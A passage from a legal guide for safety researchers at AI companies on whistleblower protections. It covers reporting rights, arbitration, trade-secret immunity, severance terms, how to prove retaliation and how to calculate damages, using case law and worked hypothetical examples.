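Some rights survive whatever an employee signs:

- She can report a possible securities violation to the SEC and collect a reward for it.
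- In California, she can report suspected violations of law to the authorities. SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make a contract that stops its safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers through the channels the statute lists.
- She can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board or the federal agency that handles discrimination.
- In Britain, any term that would stop her from making a protected disclosure is void. The EU's Whistleblower Directive similarly forbids employers to make people waive its protections.

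These are mostly rights to report. By contrast, an employee can usually accept money to give up the right to sue over a dismissal that has already happened. Courts have enforced informed settlements of past disputes even under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars waivers of its protections through an agreement or a condition of employment.

### How arbitration moves a case out of court

An arbitration clause requires both sides to take future disputes to a private decision-maker. If an employee sues anyway, the company can ask the judge to enforce the clause. If the clause is valid and covers her claim, the judge pauses the lawsuit while an arbitrator decides the claim. Arbitration has no jury, the hearing is normally private, and the employee may get fewer of the company's documents than she would in court. A court can overturn the result on a few grounds, such as corruption, but generally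 not because the arbitrator misread the law.

Arbitration can also be quicker and less formal than a trial, and an employee can still win substantial damages. In California, an arbitration clause must allow her the same remedies she could get in court, and the employer must pay the arbitrator's fees. An employer that wilfully pays late can lose the right to arbitrate. But outsiders rarely see the result, which makes it harder for them to judge how often AI companies retaliate. If the employee filed her complaint in court first, it usually stays on the public record.

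In 2019, California passed AB 51, which would have made it a crime for an employer to make arbitration of certain claims a condition of employment. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides state laws that treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts, so legislators tried to get around it by punishing the employer's demand while leaving any signed agreement enforceable. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected this approach by two votes to one, because punishing employers for demanding such agreements also discourages arbitration. A judge permanently blocked the law in January 2024.

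Congress, unlike a state, can exempt claims from arbitration agreements, and it has done so for retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. An employer cannot use a clause signed before the dispute to force such a claim into arbitration. Two federal appeals courts have held that this exemption does not cover retaliation claims under Dodd-Frank. An engineer at a listed company who brings claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and California law might therefore have to argue the Sarbanes-Oxley claim in court and the other two before an arbitrator, at the same time and with the same witnesses.

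The exception for sexual harassment is broader because it can keep a whole case in court. Ding Ding, a former drug company employee, relied on it in *Ding v. Structure Therapeutics, Inc* (2026), and the Ninth Circuit refused to send her lawsuit to arbitration. In November 2026 the same court also kept a lawsuit by eight former SpaceX employees out of arbitration, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. They say SpaceX fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged posts. The court held that they did not have to "adequately allege" harassment to avoid arbitration, which makes the exception easier for others to use. But an employee whose only complaint is about an unsafe model has no harassment dispute, so cannot use it.

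The SpaceX case matters to xAI staff because SpaceX now owns xAI and has shown that it will try to enforce arbitration clauses. But xAI does not appear to have sought to arbitrate Kim's claims. Either he signed no arbitration clause or the company has not invoked it, and a company that litigates in court for too long can lose its right to arbitrate. In 2019, Google stopped requiring its employees to arbitrate disputes, which helps explain why Chatterjee's dispute with the company is public. Meta still uses arbitration agreements, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta can proceed with July 22 layoffs of 26 workers* (2026).

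### Trade secrets and copied files

An employee who gives an agency internal test results may worry that her company will sue her for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. section 1833(b)) gives her immunity if she tells a government official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also gives her immunity if she discloses the secret in a court filing under seal, which the public cannot read. If she sues for retaliation, she can also share the secret with her own lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files it under seal.

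The immunity covers contractors and consultants, so it is broader than section 1102.5 or SB 53. It applies to federal and state trade-secret law. Employers are supposed to mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

But the immunity has several gaps:

- It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.
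- It requires a suspected violation of law, so a confidential warning to an official about a lawful danger may fall outside it.
- It does not excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into a colleague's account to get the evidence.
- It protects her from liability under trade-secret law, and does not by itself stop the company from dismissing her or suing for breach of contract.

Copying files is riskier than describing what is in them. Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a subsidiary of General Dynamics, suspected fraud against the government and copied about 11 gigabytes of company data before she left. She sued, and the company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the judgment for the company because she had taken so much material indiscriminately. The court left open whether an employee who took only what she reasonably needed might have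 a defense.

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the Californian bank BofI, gave documents to regulators and also sent a file to his mother for safekeeping. He filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2015, and the bank sued him within days. A judge let him argue that public policy excused his copying of the documents. In 2022, after more than six years of litigation, a jury awarded him $1.5 million on his own claims.

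The 2016 immunity does not guarantee that such a case will end early either. When the insurer Unum sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim at the outset. The employee first had to prove facts, such as his reason for taking the documents, to show that the immunity applied.

AI companies are increasingly willing to sue former employees over trade secrets, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. These disputes mostly involve people who join competitors. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of taking secrets for use at OpenAI. A safety researcher with evaluation results on her personal laptop could face the same kind of lawsuit, even if she took them to prove that she had warned her manager.

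She can reduce the risk by leaving the files where they are and writing down what they show, who sent them and when. Her lawyer can then demand that the company preserve the files, and can ask for copies once a lawsuit begins. If she already has copies, she should not delete them before speaking to a lawyer, because a court may treat that as destroying evidence.

### Before signing a severance agreement

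California does not require severance pay, so a company can ask an employee to release her claims in exchange for it. The company cannot make her sign a release to get wages it already owes her. A severance release usually covers every claim she has against the company, including claims she does not know about. California law would normally preserve the unknown ones, but most agreements ask her to waive that protection. If she later finds a message from her manager saying she was fired for her warnings, it will probably be too late to use it against the company.

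Suppose Dana's company offers her $75,000, three months' pay, for a full release. If her lawyer thinks she has a one-in-four chance of winning $600,000, her claim is worth about $150,000 before legal costs. She might still reasonably take the offer, since the money is certain and a lawsuit could last for years. But this comparison leaves out what she would lose by agreeing to stay silent. Nanda wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely when he signed Anthropic's agreement, and had not seriously considered declining to sign.

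An employee can negotiate most of these terms, especially if she has a plausible claim. She could ask for:

- **More time and a pause on deadlines.** Negotiation does not stop the clock on a legal claim. She needs a written agreement that does, and even that may not extend the time to complain to a government agency. Federal law gives employees aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a release of age-discrimination claims, and seven more to change their minds.
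- **Freedom to speak about safety.** The best result is no non-disparagement clause at all. Failing that, she could ask for an exception for truthful statements about AI risks, including lawful ones, which California's compulsory exception does not cover. She should also be free to reveal that the agreement exists.
- **No fixed payment for each breach.** Otherwise a few interviews could cost her more than she received.
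- **A release that binds the company too.** Without one, it could obtain her release and then sue her over confidential information. The company may insist on excluding claims it does not yet know about, so she should tell her lawyer about any files she has kept.
- **Written terms for her equity.** These should confirm that she keeps what has vested and can sell it in tender offers on the same terms as other former staff. She could also ask for some of her unvested equity, or for longer to buy shares under her options.

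## Proving that the warning caused the dismissal

An employee who has kept her right to sue still has to show that her warning caused her dismissal, and the company will almost always give another reason. Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code sets out, in two steps, what each side must prove in a claim under section 1102.5. SB 53 uses the same two steps.

The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that her protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning that it more likely than not played a part. If she does, the company can still win with the same-decision defence by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons independent of her report. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* equates with "highly probable".

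Suppose jurors think it 60% likely that Dana's report of the skipped test contributed to her dismissal, and also 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. Dana wins, because she only has to show that her claim is more likely than not, while the company has to show that its claim is "highly probable". Courts don't put an exact percentage on that standard, but it is well above 50%.

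### Lawson v. PPG

For years many courts used a test from a 1973 discrimination case, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. Under that test, once the company offered a legitimate reason for the dismissal, the employee had to prove that the reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court rejected the test for section 1102.5 claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022).

Wallen Lawson looked after the paint maker PPG's products in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor, Clarence Moore, ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to colours that customers had not asked for. Lowe's would then have to sell it at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline and told Moore he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later PPG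 dismissed Lawson for poor performance.

A federal judge threw out the claim because Lawson had not shown that this reason was a pretext. The state's highest court unanimously held that he did not have to. Justice Kruger explained that a company can have both a genuine and a retaliatory reason to dismiss someone, and the employee meets her burden by showing that the retaliatory reason contributed. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

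PPG objected that too many weak claims would now reach a jury. Kruger answered that employers can still raise the same-decision defence at summary judgment, when a judge decides a case without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. But employers must then meet the higher standard of proof, and Morrison Foerster's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Standards for Whistleblower Claims Under California Labor Code* concludes that this will make summary judgment harder for them to win.

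Employees still have good reason to look for evidence of pretext. If Dana proves that her company invented the missed deadlines, jurors may infer that it was hiding its real motive, and the company can hardly use those deadlines in its defence.

### The stricter test for a public-policy claim

An employee who brings a public-policy dismissal claim has to prove a closer link between the warning and the dismissal. Under California's model jury instruction for these claims, the protected conduct must have been a "substantial motivating reason" for the dismissal, so a minor role is not enough.

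If Dana's manager sends the personnel department a page about her missed deadlines and adds at the end that her emails about testing "haven't helped", a jury could decide that the emails contributed a little to the decision to dismiss her. Dana would have met her burden under section 1102.5, but would probably lose the public-policy claim. The company's burden is probably lighter on that claim too. Courts have borrowed the same-decision rule from discrimination law, under which an employer need only show that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway.

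### The 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) has created a rebuttable presumption in favour of an employee's claim if her employer retaliates within 90 days of protected activity, such as her report. The court must start by presuming in her favour, but the employer can overturn the presumption with evidence.

The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, not section 1102.5, so an employee who wants it should sue under both, as Kim did. If only SB 53 protects the warning, the employee may be unable to use section 98.6 and so may not get the presumption.

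Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, say he gave one of his warnings about bombs and biological weapons "in or around July 2025". xAI dismissed him on 15 September, which would be 46 to 76 days after a July warning. The 90-day period reaches back to 17 June, so a warning in late June would also fall within it. His warnings of December 2024 and January 2025 are far too early.

But the presumption applies only to protected activity, and the July warning may not qualify. Kim's August report on racial bias, which he sent between 15 and 45 days before the dismissal, is a safer basis for the presumption.

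According to the California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog, the presumption makes it easier for an employee to establish a basic case and survive early challenges. Its effect at trial is less clear, because the statute does not say how much evidence the employer needs to rebut it. Some presumptions in California disappear as soon as the other side produces evidence against them, while others require that side to prove the opposite. If this presumption is the first kind, a company could remove it with credible evidence that the employee performed poorly. She would then have to prove causation in the ordinary way, though she could still use the timing of her dismissal as evidence.

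An employee dismissed on the 91st day can still sue, but without the presumption.

### What a successful same-decision defence does

An employee can prove that retaliation contributed to a dismissal and still receive nothing. Donald Ververka ran a state veterans' home in Yountville, California, and reported problems such as broken lifts and a lack of heating. In May 2017 he repeated many of his concerns to the head of the state's veterans department. Within days a senior official recommended his removal, and he lost the job the next day. The official cited poor management as the reason, including expensive emergency repair contracts that better planning would have avoided.

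In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), the jury found that Ververka's protected disclosures had contributed to the recommendation, but also that the department would have made it at that time anyway. The California Court of Appeal refused him both a declaration that the department had broken the law and his legal fees, because it read section 1102.6 as treating the same-decision defence as a complete defence.

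*Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025) confirmed that employees can be left with their own legal bills if the employer proves it would have acted the same way without their report. D'Andre Lampkin, a sheriff's deputy, reported a confrontation with a retired deputy and said the man's friends then retaliated against him. The jury found that his protected activity was a factor in the department's actions, but that the department would have taken them anyway. The trial judge still awarded him $400,000 in legal fees and about $52,000 in costs, but the Court of Appeal reversed both awards. An employee in Lampkin's position may also have to pay the employer's court costs, though not normally its lawyers' fees.

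Discrimination law is more favourable to employees on this point. If discrimination was a substantial factor in a dismissal, a successful same-decision defence rules out damages and reinstatement, but a court can still declare that the employer did wrong and award legal fees. The California Supreme Court reasoned that a complete defence would weaken the deterrent against discrimination. The same argument seems to apply to whistleblowers. But the judges in *Ververka* pointed out that a contributing factor can be very minor, and worried that without a complete defence employers would be liable for little more than stray remarks. The legislature also offset the defence by requiring employers to meet a higher standard of proof than in a discrimination case.

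An employer can sometimes prove the defence without a trial. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), Cynthia Vatalaro said the county had removed her from a new post because she complained that her duties were below her grade. A memo from her supervisor listed specific incidents of insubordination, disrespect and dishonesty. Vatalaro's own emails supported some of it, including one in which she declined a meeting because she wanted to "make valuable use of my time". Vatalaro argued that she was competent and had never received written discipline. The California Court of Appeal accepted that she was competent, but the county had removed her for her conduct, and undisputed testimony showed that her managers had warned her orally.

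An AI company could use a safety researcher's angry messages in a similar way. If Dana calls her manager a coward in the email where she reports the skipped test, the report is still protected, but the company may say it dismissed her for the insult.

### Federal claims after Murray v. UBS

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses almost the same two steps as section 1102.6. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his research. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, recommended removing him from his post, and UBS dismissed him about a month after he reported the pressure a second time. A jury awarded him $903,300.

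An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). It took the phrase to mean something like hostility, which the Act does not require. A manager who likes an engineer but dismisses her because her fraud report upset an important customer has still broken the law. The same-decision defence depends on whether the company would have dismissed "an otherwise identical employee" who had made no report.

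In *Lawson*, by contrast, Kruger wrote that a section 1102.5 claim requires proof of retaliatory intent. The two rulings probably differ less than their wording suggests. Both laws require the employee to show that the company acted partly because of her report, and Kruger did not say that an employee must also prove a personal grudge.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit again threw out the verdict for Murray, by two votes to one. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority held that a whistleblower's report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The report affects how the company handles the dismissal but may play no part in the reason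 for it.

Murray, who first sued in 2012, argued in his petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), that eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. On 24 November 2025, the justices declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). A judge ordered a retrial the following February, and the parties settled in March, as Jarvis reported in *UBS Whistleblower Suit Ends In Settlement After Retrial Order* (2026).

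An Anthropic or xAI employee may therefore find a Sarbanes-Oxley claim easier to prove in San Francisco than in New York. The federal appeals court that covers California has used the broader definition, and Kruger quoted it in *Lawson* when explaining the state's own test.

### The evidence that decides these cases

Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for raising a warning, so most employees have to prove their case with circumstantial evidence. The company holds much of that evidence until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath.

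**Dated written warnings** prove what the employee said, who received it and whether it came before the decision to dismiss her. Kim has his August 2025 report, but his lawyers do not say whether he put his earlier warnings in writing. If he did not, he will need witnesses such as Hendrycks to confirm them.

**The decision-maker's knowledge** matters because a manager who never heard of a warning cannot have acted on it, though he may have relied on somebody who had. During deliberations, the jurors in Murray's trial asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or anyone who had contributed to it, even by declining to fight for Murray. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about his reports had affected the decision because of them. An employee therefore needs to know who recommended her dismissal as well as who approved it. Kim has less trouble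 showing knowledge than most employees, because he says that Ba received the report and dismissed him in person.

Past reviews help most when they contradict the company's reason for the dismissal. Murray's strong review contradicted it because his supervisor turned against him soon afterwards. Kim can point to his promotion in December 2024, but it came nine months before the dismissal and is not evidence about the safety project that Ba told him was "not working out". A message from the summer of 2025 praising that project would help him more.

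**Changing explanations** suggest that the company chose its reason after it had made its decision. Jurors will want to know whether the explanations conflict, since an employer may only be adding detail. The change is more suspicious when a company tells an employee it is closing her project and then tells the court she was rude to colleagues than when it first mentions "conduct" and later lists the incidents. Sacramento County benefited from having recorded its reasons in a memo before Vatalaro lost her post.

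**Treatment of colleagues** may be the best evidence of what the company would have done without the warning. The employee looks for people who committed the same fault, gave no warning and kept their jobs, while the company looks for people who gave the same warning and weren't dismissed. xAI could make the second argument against Kim, whose lawyers say that Hendrycks and others also raised safety concerns with Ba. They do not allege that xAI dismissed any of the others, only that most of the safety team left after Kim's dismissal. Kim can answer that he was the one who wrote the report on bias and that he was about to present his work to the company's leaders.

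### When the company blames poor performance

*Lawson* shows how much can depend on who measured the performance. PPG could point to sales targets that Lawson often missed and to low scores from visits on which managers watched him work. It put him on an improvement plan in the spring of 2017, the same season he says Moore first ordered him to mistint paint, so some of the criticism seems to have come before his complaints. But Lawson received the highest possible rating on the first visit, the only one Moore did not attend, and Moore went on judging him after the complaints. The sales figures are better evidence for PPG because they depended less on Moore's opinion.

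Safety research has few measures as simple as paint sales. Suppose Dana's company says it dismissed her because she had finished only 12 evaluations in six months, against a target of 20. To prove the same-decision defence, it would need:

- the target in writing, from before her report;
- criticism of her pace from the same period;
- examples of other testers it had dismissed for a similar shortfall.

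Dana would ask for the whole team's figures. If three colleagues had each finished 10 to 13 evaluations and still worked there, the company would struggle to show that it would probably have dismissed her anyway, let alone that this was highly probable. She would also compare her own figures before and after the report. If she had been finishing four evaluations a month until her manager halved her computing budget, the company may have caused the shortfall it complains about.

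In Gruendel's dispute with Figure AI, any reviews that criticised his work before he gave his warnings would help the company a great deal. If its first written criticism appeared only after he sued, a jury may well doubt it.

### When the company says she mishandled information

To prove the same-decision defence, the company has to show that it would have dismissed an employee who committed the same breach of policy but gave no warning. A real breach is not enough by itself, because it shows only that the company could have dismissed the employee.

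Suppose Dana sends unreleased test results to an outside evaluator on 3 March without permission. On 10 March she reports the skipped test to her manager. The company starts examining her account on 12 March, finds the message and dismisses her on 20 March. According to its records, seven other employees sent out similar files in the past year. The company gave two of them written warnings and did not discipline the other five. Dana broke the rule, but the company has little evidence that it dismisses people for doing so. If it had dismissed six of the seven, its defence would be much stronger.

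The date the investigation started is just as important. If the company opened it on 5 March, after an automatic alert about the file, it can argue that Dana's report five days later made no difference. If it searched her account only because of the report, she can argue that it would not otherwise have found the breach or dismissed her. The company should produce the alert or complaint that prompted the investigation, the access logs, the written policy and its disciplinary records. Dana should look for evidence that she had permission, or that her managers routinely tolerated that kind of sharing.

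If the files contained trade secrets, the company could also invoke the trade-secret exclusion in section 1102.5. Dana would have to dispute that the results were trade secrets or show that the company was really punishing her for the report.

If Korbak, Balesni and Wang sued OpenAI, each would first have to identify a protected report, such as an internal complaint about a suspected violation, because their public posts and contact with METR are probably not protected. OpenAI would then need separate evidence about each of them, beyond a press statement about a "breach of trust". For Korbak, it would need the messages he sent to METR and the rule they broke. For Wang, it would need logs showing when she opened the executive's email, and an explanation of why that exceeded her permission.

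### Common mistakes

Many employees give their warnings only in conversation. The law can protect an oral report, but a year later the manager may remember it differently. An employee can reduce this risk by sending a short email the same day: "To confirm what I told you this afternoon, we released the model without the biological test that our published framework promises." If a report is anonymous, the company can say that it did not know who made it. Lawson avoided this problem by also confronting Moore directly. Section 1102.5 also covers an employee whom the company merely suspects of having reported.

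Safety staff also tend to phrase their concerns as technical advice. If Dana writes "I'd suggest rerunning the biological evaluation before launch", her manager can say that he took it as one of many suggestions and had no reason to resent it. Her wording then weakens both her case on causation and her claim that she reported a violation. She should say that she thinks the company is breaking a rule, and why.

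She should be ready to repeat that explanation under oath. When the county's lawyer asked Vatalaro whether she had understood her job description to violate civil service rules, she eventually answered, "I don't know." She later signed a statement that she had believed the job description violated them, but the California Court of Appeal disregarded the statement because of her earlier answer. The judges doubted that the law requires an actual belief, since an employee can have reasonable cause to believe something without believing it. But they left the question open, so an employee would be unwise to rely on their doubts.

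Taking documents in breach of company policy can do even more damage, because it risks a countersuit and may give the company an independent reason for dismissal that it previously lacked. Suppose Dana reports the skipped test on Monday and copies 4,000 files to a personal drive on Wednesday. If the company dismisses her on Friday and can show that it always dismisses people for copying on that scale, she may lose a case she would have won if it had dismissed her on Tuesday. If the company discovers the copying only after dismissing her, the copying cannot have been the reason, though it may still reduce what she can recover.

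## Compensatory damages, with a worked calculation

An employee who proves that she lost her job because of retaliation can ask for enough money to put her where she would have been if the company had kept her. Most workers mainly lose salary, but a researcher at an AI company may mainly lose equity, which can be worth several times as much and is much harder to value.

### Lost pay and benefits

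Back pay covers earnings lost up to the judgment. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3903P. Damages From Employer for Wrongful Discharge (Economic Damage)* (2025), a model jury instruction, it includes the benefits and pay rises the employee would have received. Health insurance and retirement contributions therefore count too.

The jury then adds front pay for as long as the job was "reasonably certain to continue". It considers the employee's age, performance and plans, and whether the company was likely to keep running the operation she worked in. *What about my stock* (2021), by the employment lawyers Lee and Loisel, cites federal appeals decisions that upheld front pay for about eleven years in one case and more than twenty in another. Both employers were railways, where people often stay until they retire.

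AI researchers change jobs far more often. A company would probably argue that the employee would have left within a year or two anyway, and would look for messages in which she talked about quitting. If it later dissolved her team, it could say her job would have ended then, though this is less convincing if it found other jobs for her colleagues. Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, say his employment at xAI "would have continued indefinitely". They also say most of the safety team left after his dismissal, so xAI may reply that he would have left too.

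Because the employee receives front pay all at once, the jury reduces it to its present value, the sum that would grow to the lost amount if she invested it. At 4% a year, $100,000 that she would have earned a year from now is worth about $96,000 today.

Her misconduct can also shorten the period. If the company discovers after the dismissal that she had copied files, and proves it would have dismissed her for that, a court will usually award lost pay only up to the date of discovery.

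### Looking for another job

A dismissed employee has to make reasonable efforts to find comparable work, which lawyers call mitigating her losses. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3963. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the company must prove that a substantially similar job was available, that she did not make reasonable efforts to get it, and how much it would have paid.

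She doesn't have to accept an inferior job. An alignment researcher could probably turn down routine software work, or a post in another city, without reducing her damages. Working for herself can count as a reasonable effort if she tries hard to make the business succeed. But if she finds a comparable job and loses it through her own misconduct, the company can deduct what she would have earned by keeping it.

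The company can deduct what she actually earns in a comparable job. California's appeal courts disagree about whether it can also deduct pay from an inferior one. The court in *Villacorta v. Cemex Cement* (2013) held that an employer could not, but the court in *Martinez v. Rite Aid* (2021) expressly disagreed. The conflict could matter to Kim, who now leads a nonprofit. If a judge considered that post inferior to his job at xAI, whether his salary there reduces his award would depend on which ruling the judge followed.

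### Counting the lost shares

Equity normally vests in instalments over several years, and the employee forfeits the rest when she leaves. If she would have received 2,500 shares every three months and the jury finds that she would have stayed for another two years, she has lost 20,000 shares. If vesting also depended on a target, such as a product launch, she also has to show that the company would have met it.

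Lee and Loisel report that most judges and arbitrators hear evidence on lost equity, but that employers often dispute whether the law allows damages for it. Employers commonly object that the equity plan cancels unvested shares when a job ends. Microsoft made this argument against Charles Knox, a manager whose option agreements valued his unvested options at "zero dollars" once he left for any reason.

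Judge Webster of the Washington State Court of Appeals rejected the argument in *Knox v. Microsoft Corp* (1998). Knox sought compensation for what he lost because Microsoft had broken his employment contract, including the options. He did not claim that Microsoft had broken the option agreements themselves. The ruling does not bind California's courts, but its reasoning is persuasive, because courts award lost salary to wrongfully dismissed employees even though salary also stops when a job ends.

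### Choosing the price

Courts have valued lost shares at the price on the day of the dismissal, at the price when the employee tried to exercise her options, and at the highest price within a reasonable period afterwards. The choice can matter even when the dates are only a few days apart. Anthropic sold its shares to investors at $83 each in November 2026. They opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 the next (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), so a block of 10,000 shares lost $232,000 in two days. By 24 November the price had fallen below $83 (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026), but it recovered in early December.

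Judges are suspicious of an employee who says, years later, that she would have sold her shares on the best possible day. She needs evidence of her plans that does not depend on hindsight. A record of selling earlier shares as soon as they vested would be persuasive, as would a standing instruction to her broker.

For options, the jury must subtract the exercise price, which is what she would have paid for each share. An option to buy at $60 is worth $40 if she can exercise it at once and sell the share for $100. Her gain rises to $140 if the share price doubles to $200, but she gains nothing if it halves to $50.

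### Private companies and later listings

A private company's shares have no daily market price, so each side will choose the estimate that suits it. The lowest is often the "409A" valuation, an appraisal that companies obtain for tax purposes. The price in a funding round is usually higher. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). But these investors often buy shares with special rights, so an employee's ordinary shares may be worth less. The price in a staff tender offer can be a better guide.

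*Shah v. Skillz Inc* (California Court of Appeal, 2024) shows how much a company's later stock-market listing can add to damages. Gautam Shah joined Skillz, a mobile-games company, in 2015 and accepted less cash in exchange for options. In January 2018 he asked for a promotion and more pay. Days later Skillz searched his email, found that he had sent a confidential report to his personal account, and dismissed him for cause, which cancelled even his vested options. Shah said he had wanted to read the report at home. The jury decided that Skillz had used the email as a pretext.

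Skillz listed its shares in December 2020, before the trial. Its expert valued Shah's options at $41,032, using the tax appraisal from around the time of his dismissal. Shah's expert used share prices from after the listing and reached about $11.5 million. The jury awarded $11.56 million, and the trial judge reduced this to $4.36 million. The California Court of Appeal then raised it to $6.694 million, about 163 times Skillz's preferred figure. Skillz's expert had given $6.694 million as an alternative estimate, based on the average share price over roughly three months after staff were first free to sell all their shares.

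The judges used the later price for two main reasons. Shah could not have bought replacement shares when he lost his job, because no ready market existed, and both sides had understood from the start that the options would pay off if the company went public. Using the earlier price, the judges wrote, would let a private company take away a dismissed employee's options "with relative impunity".

*Shah* helps AI staff at private companies but does not guarantee them the listing price. It was a contract case about options that had already vested, whereas a researcher claiming unvested shares must also prove that she would have stayed long enough to receive them. Shah also had good evidence that he would have kept his shares until the listing. Shortly before his dismissal he had offered to work for shares instead of a salary, and afterwards he had tried to exercise some options.

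Skillz might have done better if it had argued at trial for the price in private sales, 96 cents a share in late 2018. OpenAI could make that argument about an employee who regularly sold shares in its tender offers. Using a later price can also hurt the employee, because the jury may conclude that she lost very little if the company's shares have collapsed by the time of the trial.

Kim's lawyers could rely on *Shah* to argue that his equity should be valued at a share price from after SpaceX's listing. They would need to show how his xAI equity would have converted into SpaceX shares and how much of it would have vested.

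If nobody can value the equity reliably, Lee and Loisel suggest asking the court to order the company to hand over the equity itself. The employee would then bear the risk that it never becomes worth anything.

### When a company dismisses someone to keep her equity

An employee need not have reported anything to sue for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, as Kim does. The claim could therefore help a researcher whose warning the whistleblower statutes do not protect.

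In *Guz*, a case about Bechtel's closure of a work unit, the Supreme Court of California held that the covenant cannot add terms the two sides never agreed to. An at-will contract contains no promise of continued employment, so an arbitrary dismissal does not break the covenant by itself. But in a footnote quoted in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the court said the covenant might protect an at-will employee whose dismissal was "a mere pretext to cheat the worker out of another contract benefit". The court's example was pay the employee had already earned.

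xAI can answer Kim's allegation about his equity by pointing out that unvested equity is not yet earned. Kim's position would be much stronger if a large instalment was due within days, but his complaint gives no vesting dates.

Even if he wins on the implied covenant claim, he can recover only contract damages. Chief Justice Lucas, summarizing *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), explained that an employee dismissed in breach of public policy can seek tort damages, which can include emotional distress and punitive damages, but an employee who sues for breach of the implied covenant gets only what the contract would have provided. *Guz* confirmed that the remedy is "solely contractual", even when the employer acted in bad faith.

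For Kim, that could still be a large sum, because the value of the lost equity is a contract loss. He could not collect it twice if he also won his retaliation claim. His lawyers also ask for legal fees on the contract claim under an unpaid-wages statute. If his equity consisted of options, *Shah* would be an obstacle, because it held that options are not wages under the Labor Code. That holding ended Shah's retaliation claim, which depended on a right to wages, but it would not end a claim based on a safety warning.

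### Distress and reputation

Jurors have no formula for emotional distress. They can award money for anxiety, humiliation or lost sleep based on the employee's testimony alone. A therapist's evidence makes a large award easier to defend, but it also lets the company ask for some of the employee's medical records.

Damage to her reputation can cause both economic and non-economic loss. If another laboratory withdraws a job offer because it believes she leaked information, the salary she would have earned is an economic loss and belongs with her lost pay. Her humiliation at having colleagues believe it is a non-economic loss. The jury should not count that salary under both.

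### Interest, penalties and legal fees

California courts can add interest for the time the employee waited for her money. The usual rate before judgment is 7% a year, or 10% on a contract claim if the contract sets no rate. After judgment, the company generally owes 10% a year until it pays.

The civil penalty of up to $10,000 is small by comparison. Under *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024), the Labor Commissioner must consider when setting it how serious the violation was, how much harm it did and whether it discouraged others from using their rights. Section 98.6 carries the same maximum penalty, but an employee might not receive both for one dismissal.

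Judges usually start calculating a fee award under section 1102.5 by multiplying the hours the employee's lawyers reasonably worked by a market rate, so the fees can exceed the damages in a small case. A public-policy claim does not carry the same right to fees, which is another reason to bring both claims.

### A worked example

Ruth, a hypothetical safety researcher at a publicly traded AI company in San Francisco, earns $400,000 a year and has 30,000 unvested shares worth $100 each, or $3 million in total. The company fires her for reporting that it broke the law. After eight months without work, she takes a comparable job at $300,000 a year. Her case reaches trial two years after she was fired.

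The calculation needs some further assumptions:

- Her shares would have vested evenly over the three years after her dismissal, and the jury finds that she would have stayed that long.
- The share price is still $100 at the trial.
- Her benefits were worth $30,000 a year. Her new employer provides equivalent benefits but no shares.
- The $100,000 gap between her old and new salaries lasts for one more year after the trial.
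- The jury discounts future losses at 4% a year. They would have arrived about six months after the trial on average, so it takes off about 2%.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Back pay | $800,000 over two years, less $400,000 earned in 16 months at the new job | $400,000 |
| Lost benefits | Eight months at $2,500 | $20,000 |
| Shares that would have vested before trial | 20,000 at $100 | $2,000,000 |
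| Front pay | $100,000, less 2% | $98,000 |
| Shares that would have vested after trial | 10,000 at $100, less 2% | $980,000 |
| Distress and harm to reputation | Invented jury award | $150,000 |
| Interest before judgment | 7% a year on back pay and benefits, from when she lost them | $40,000 |
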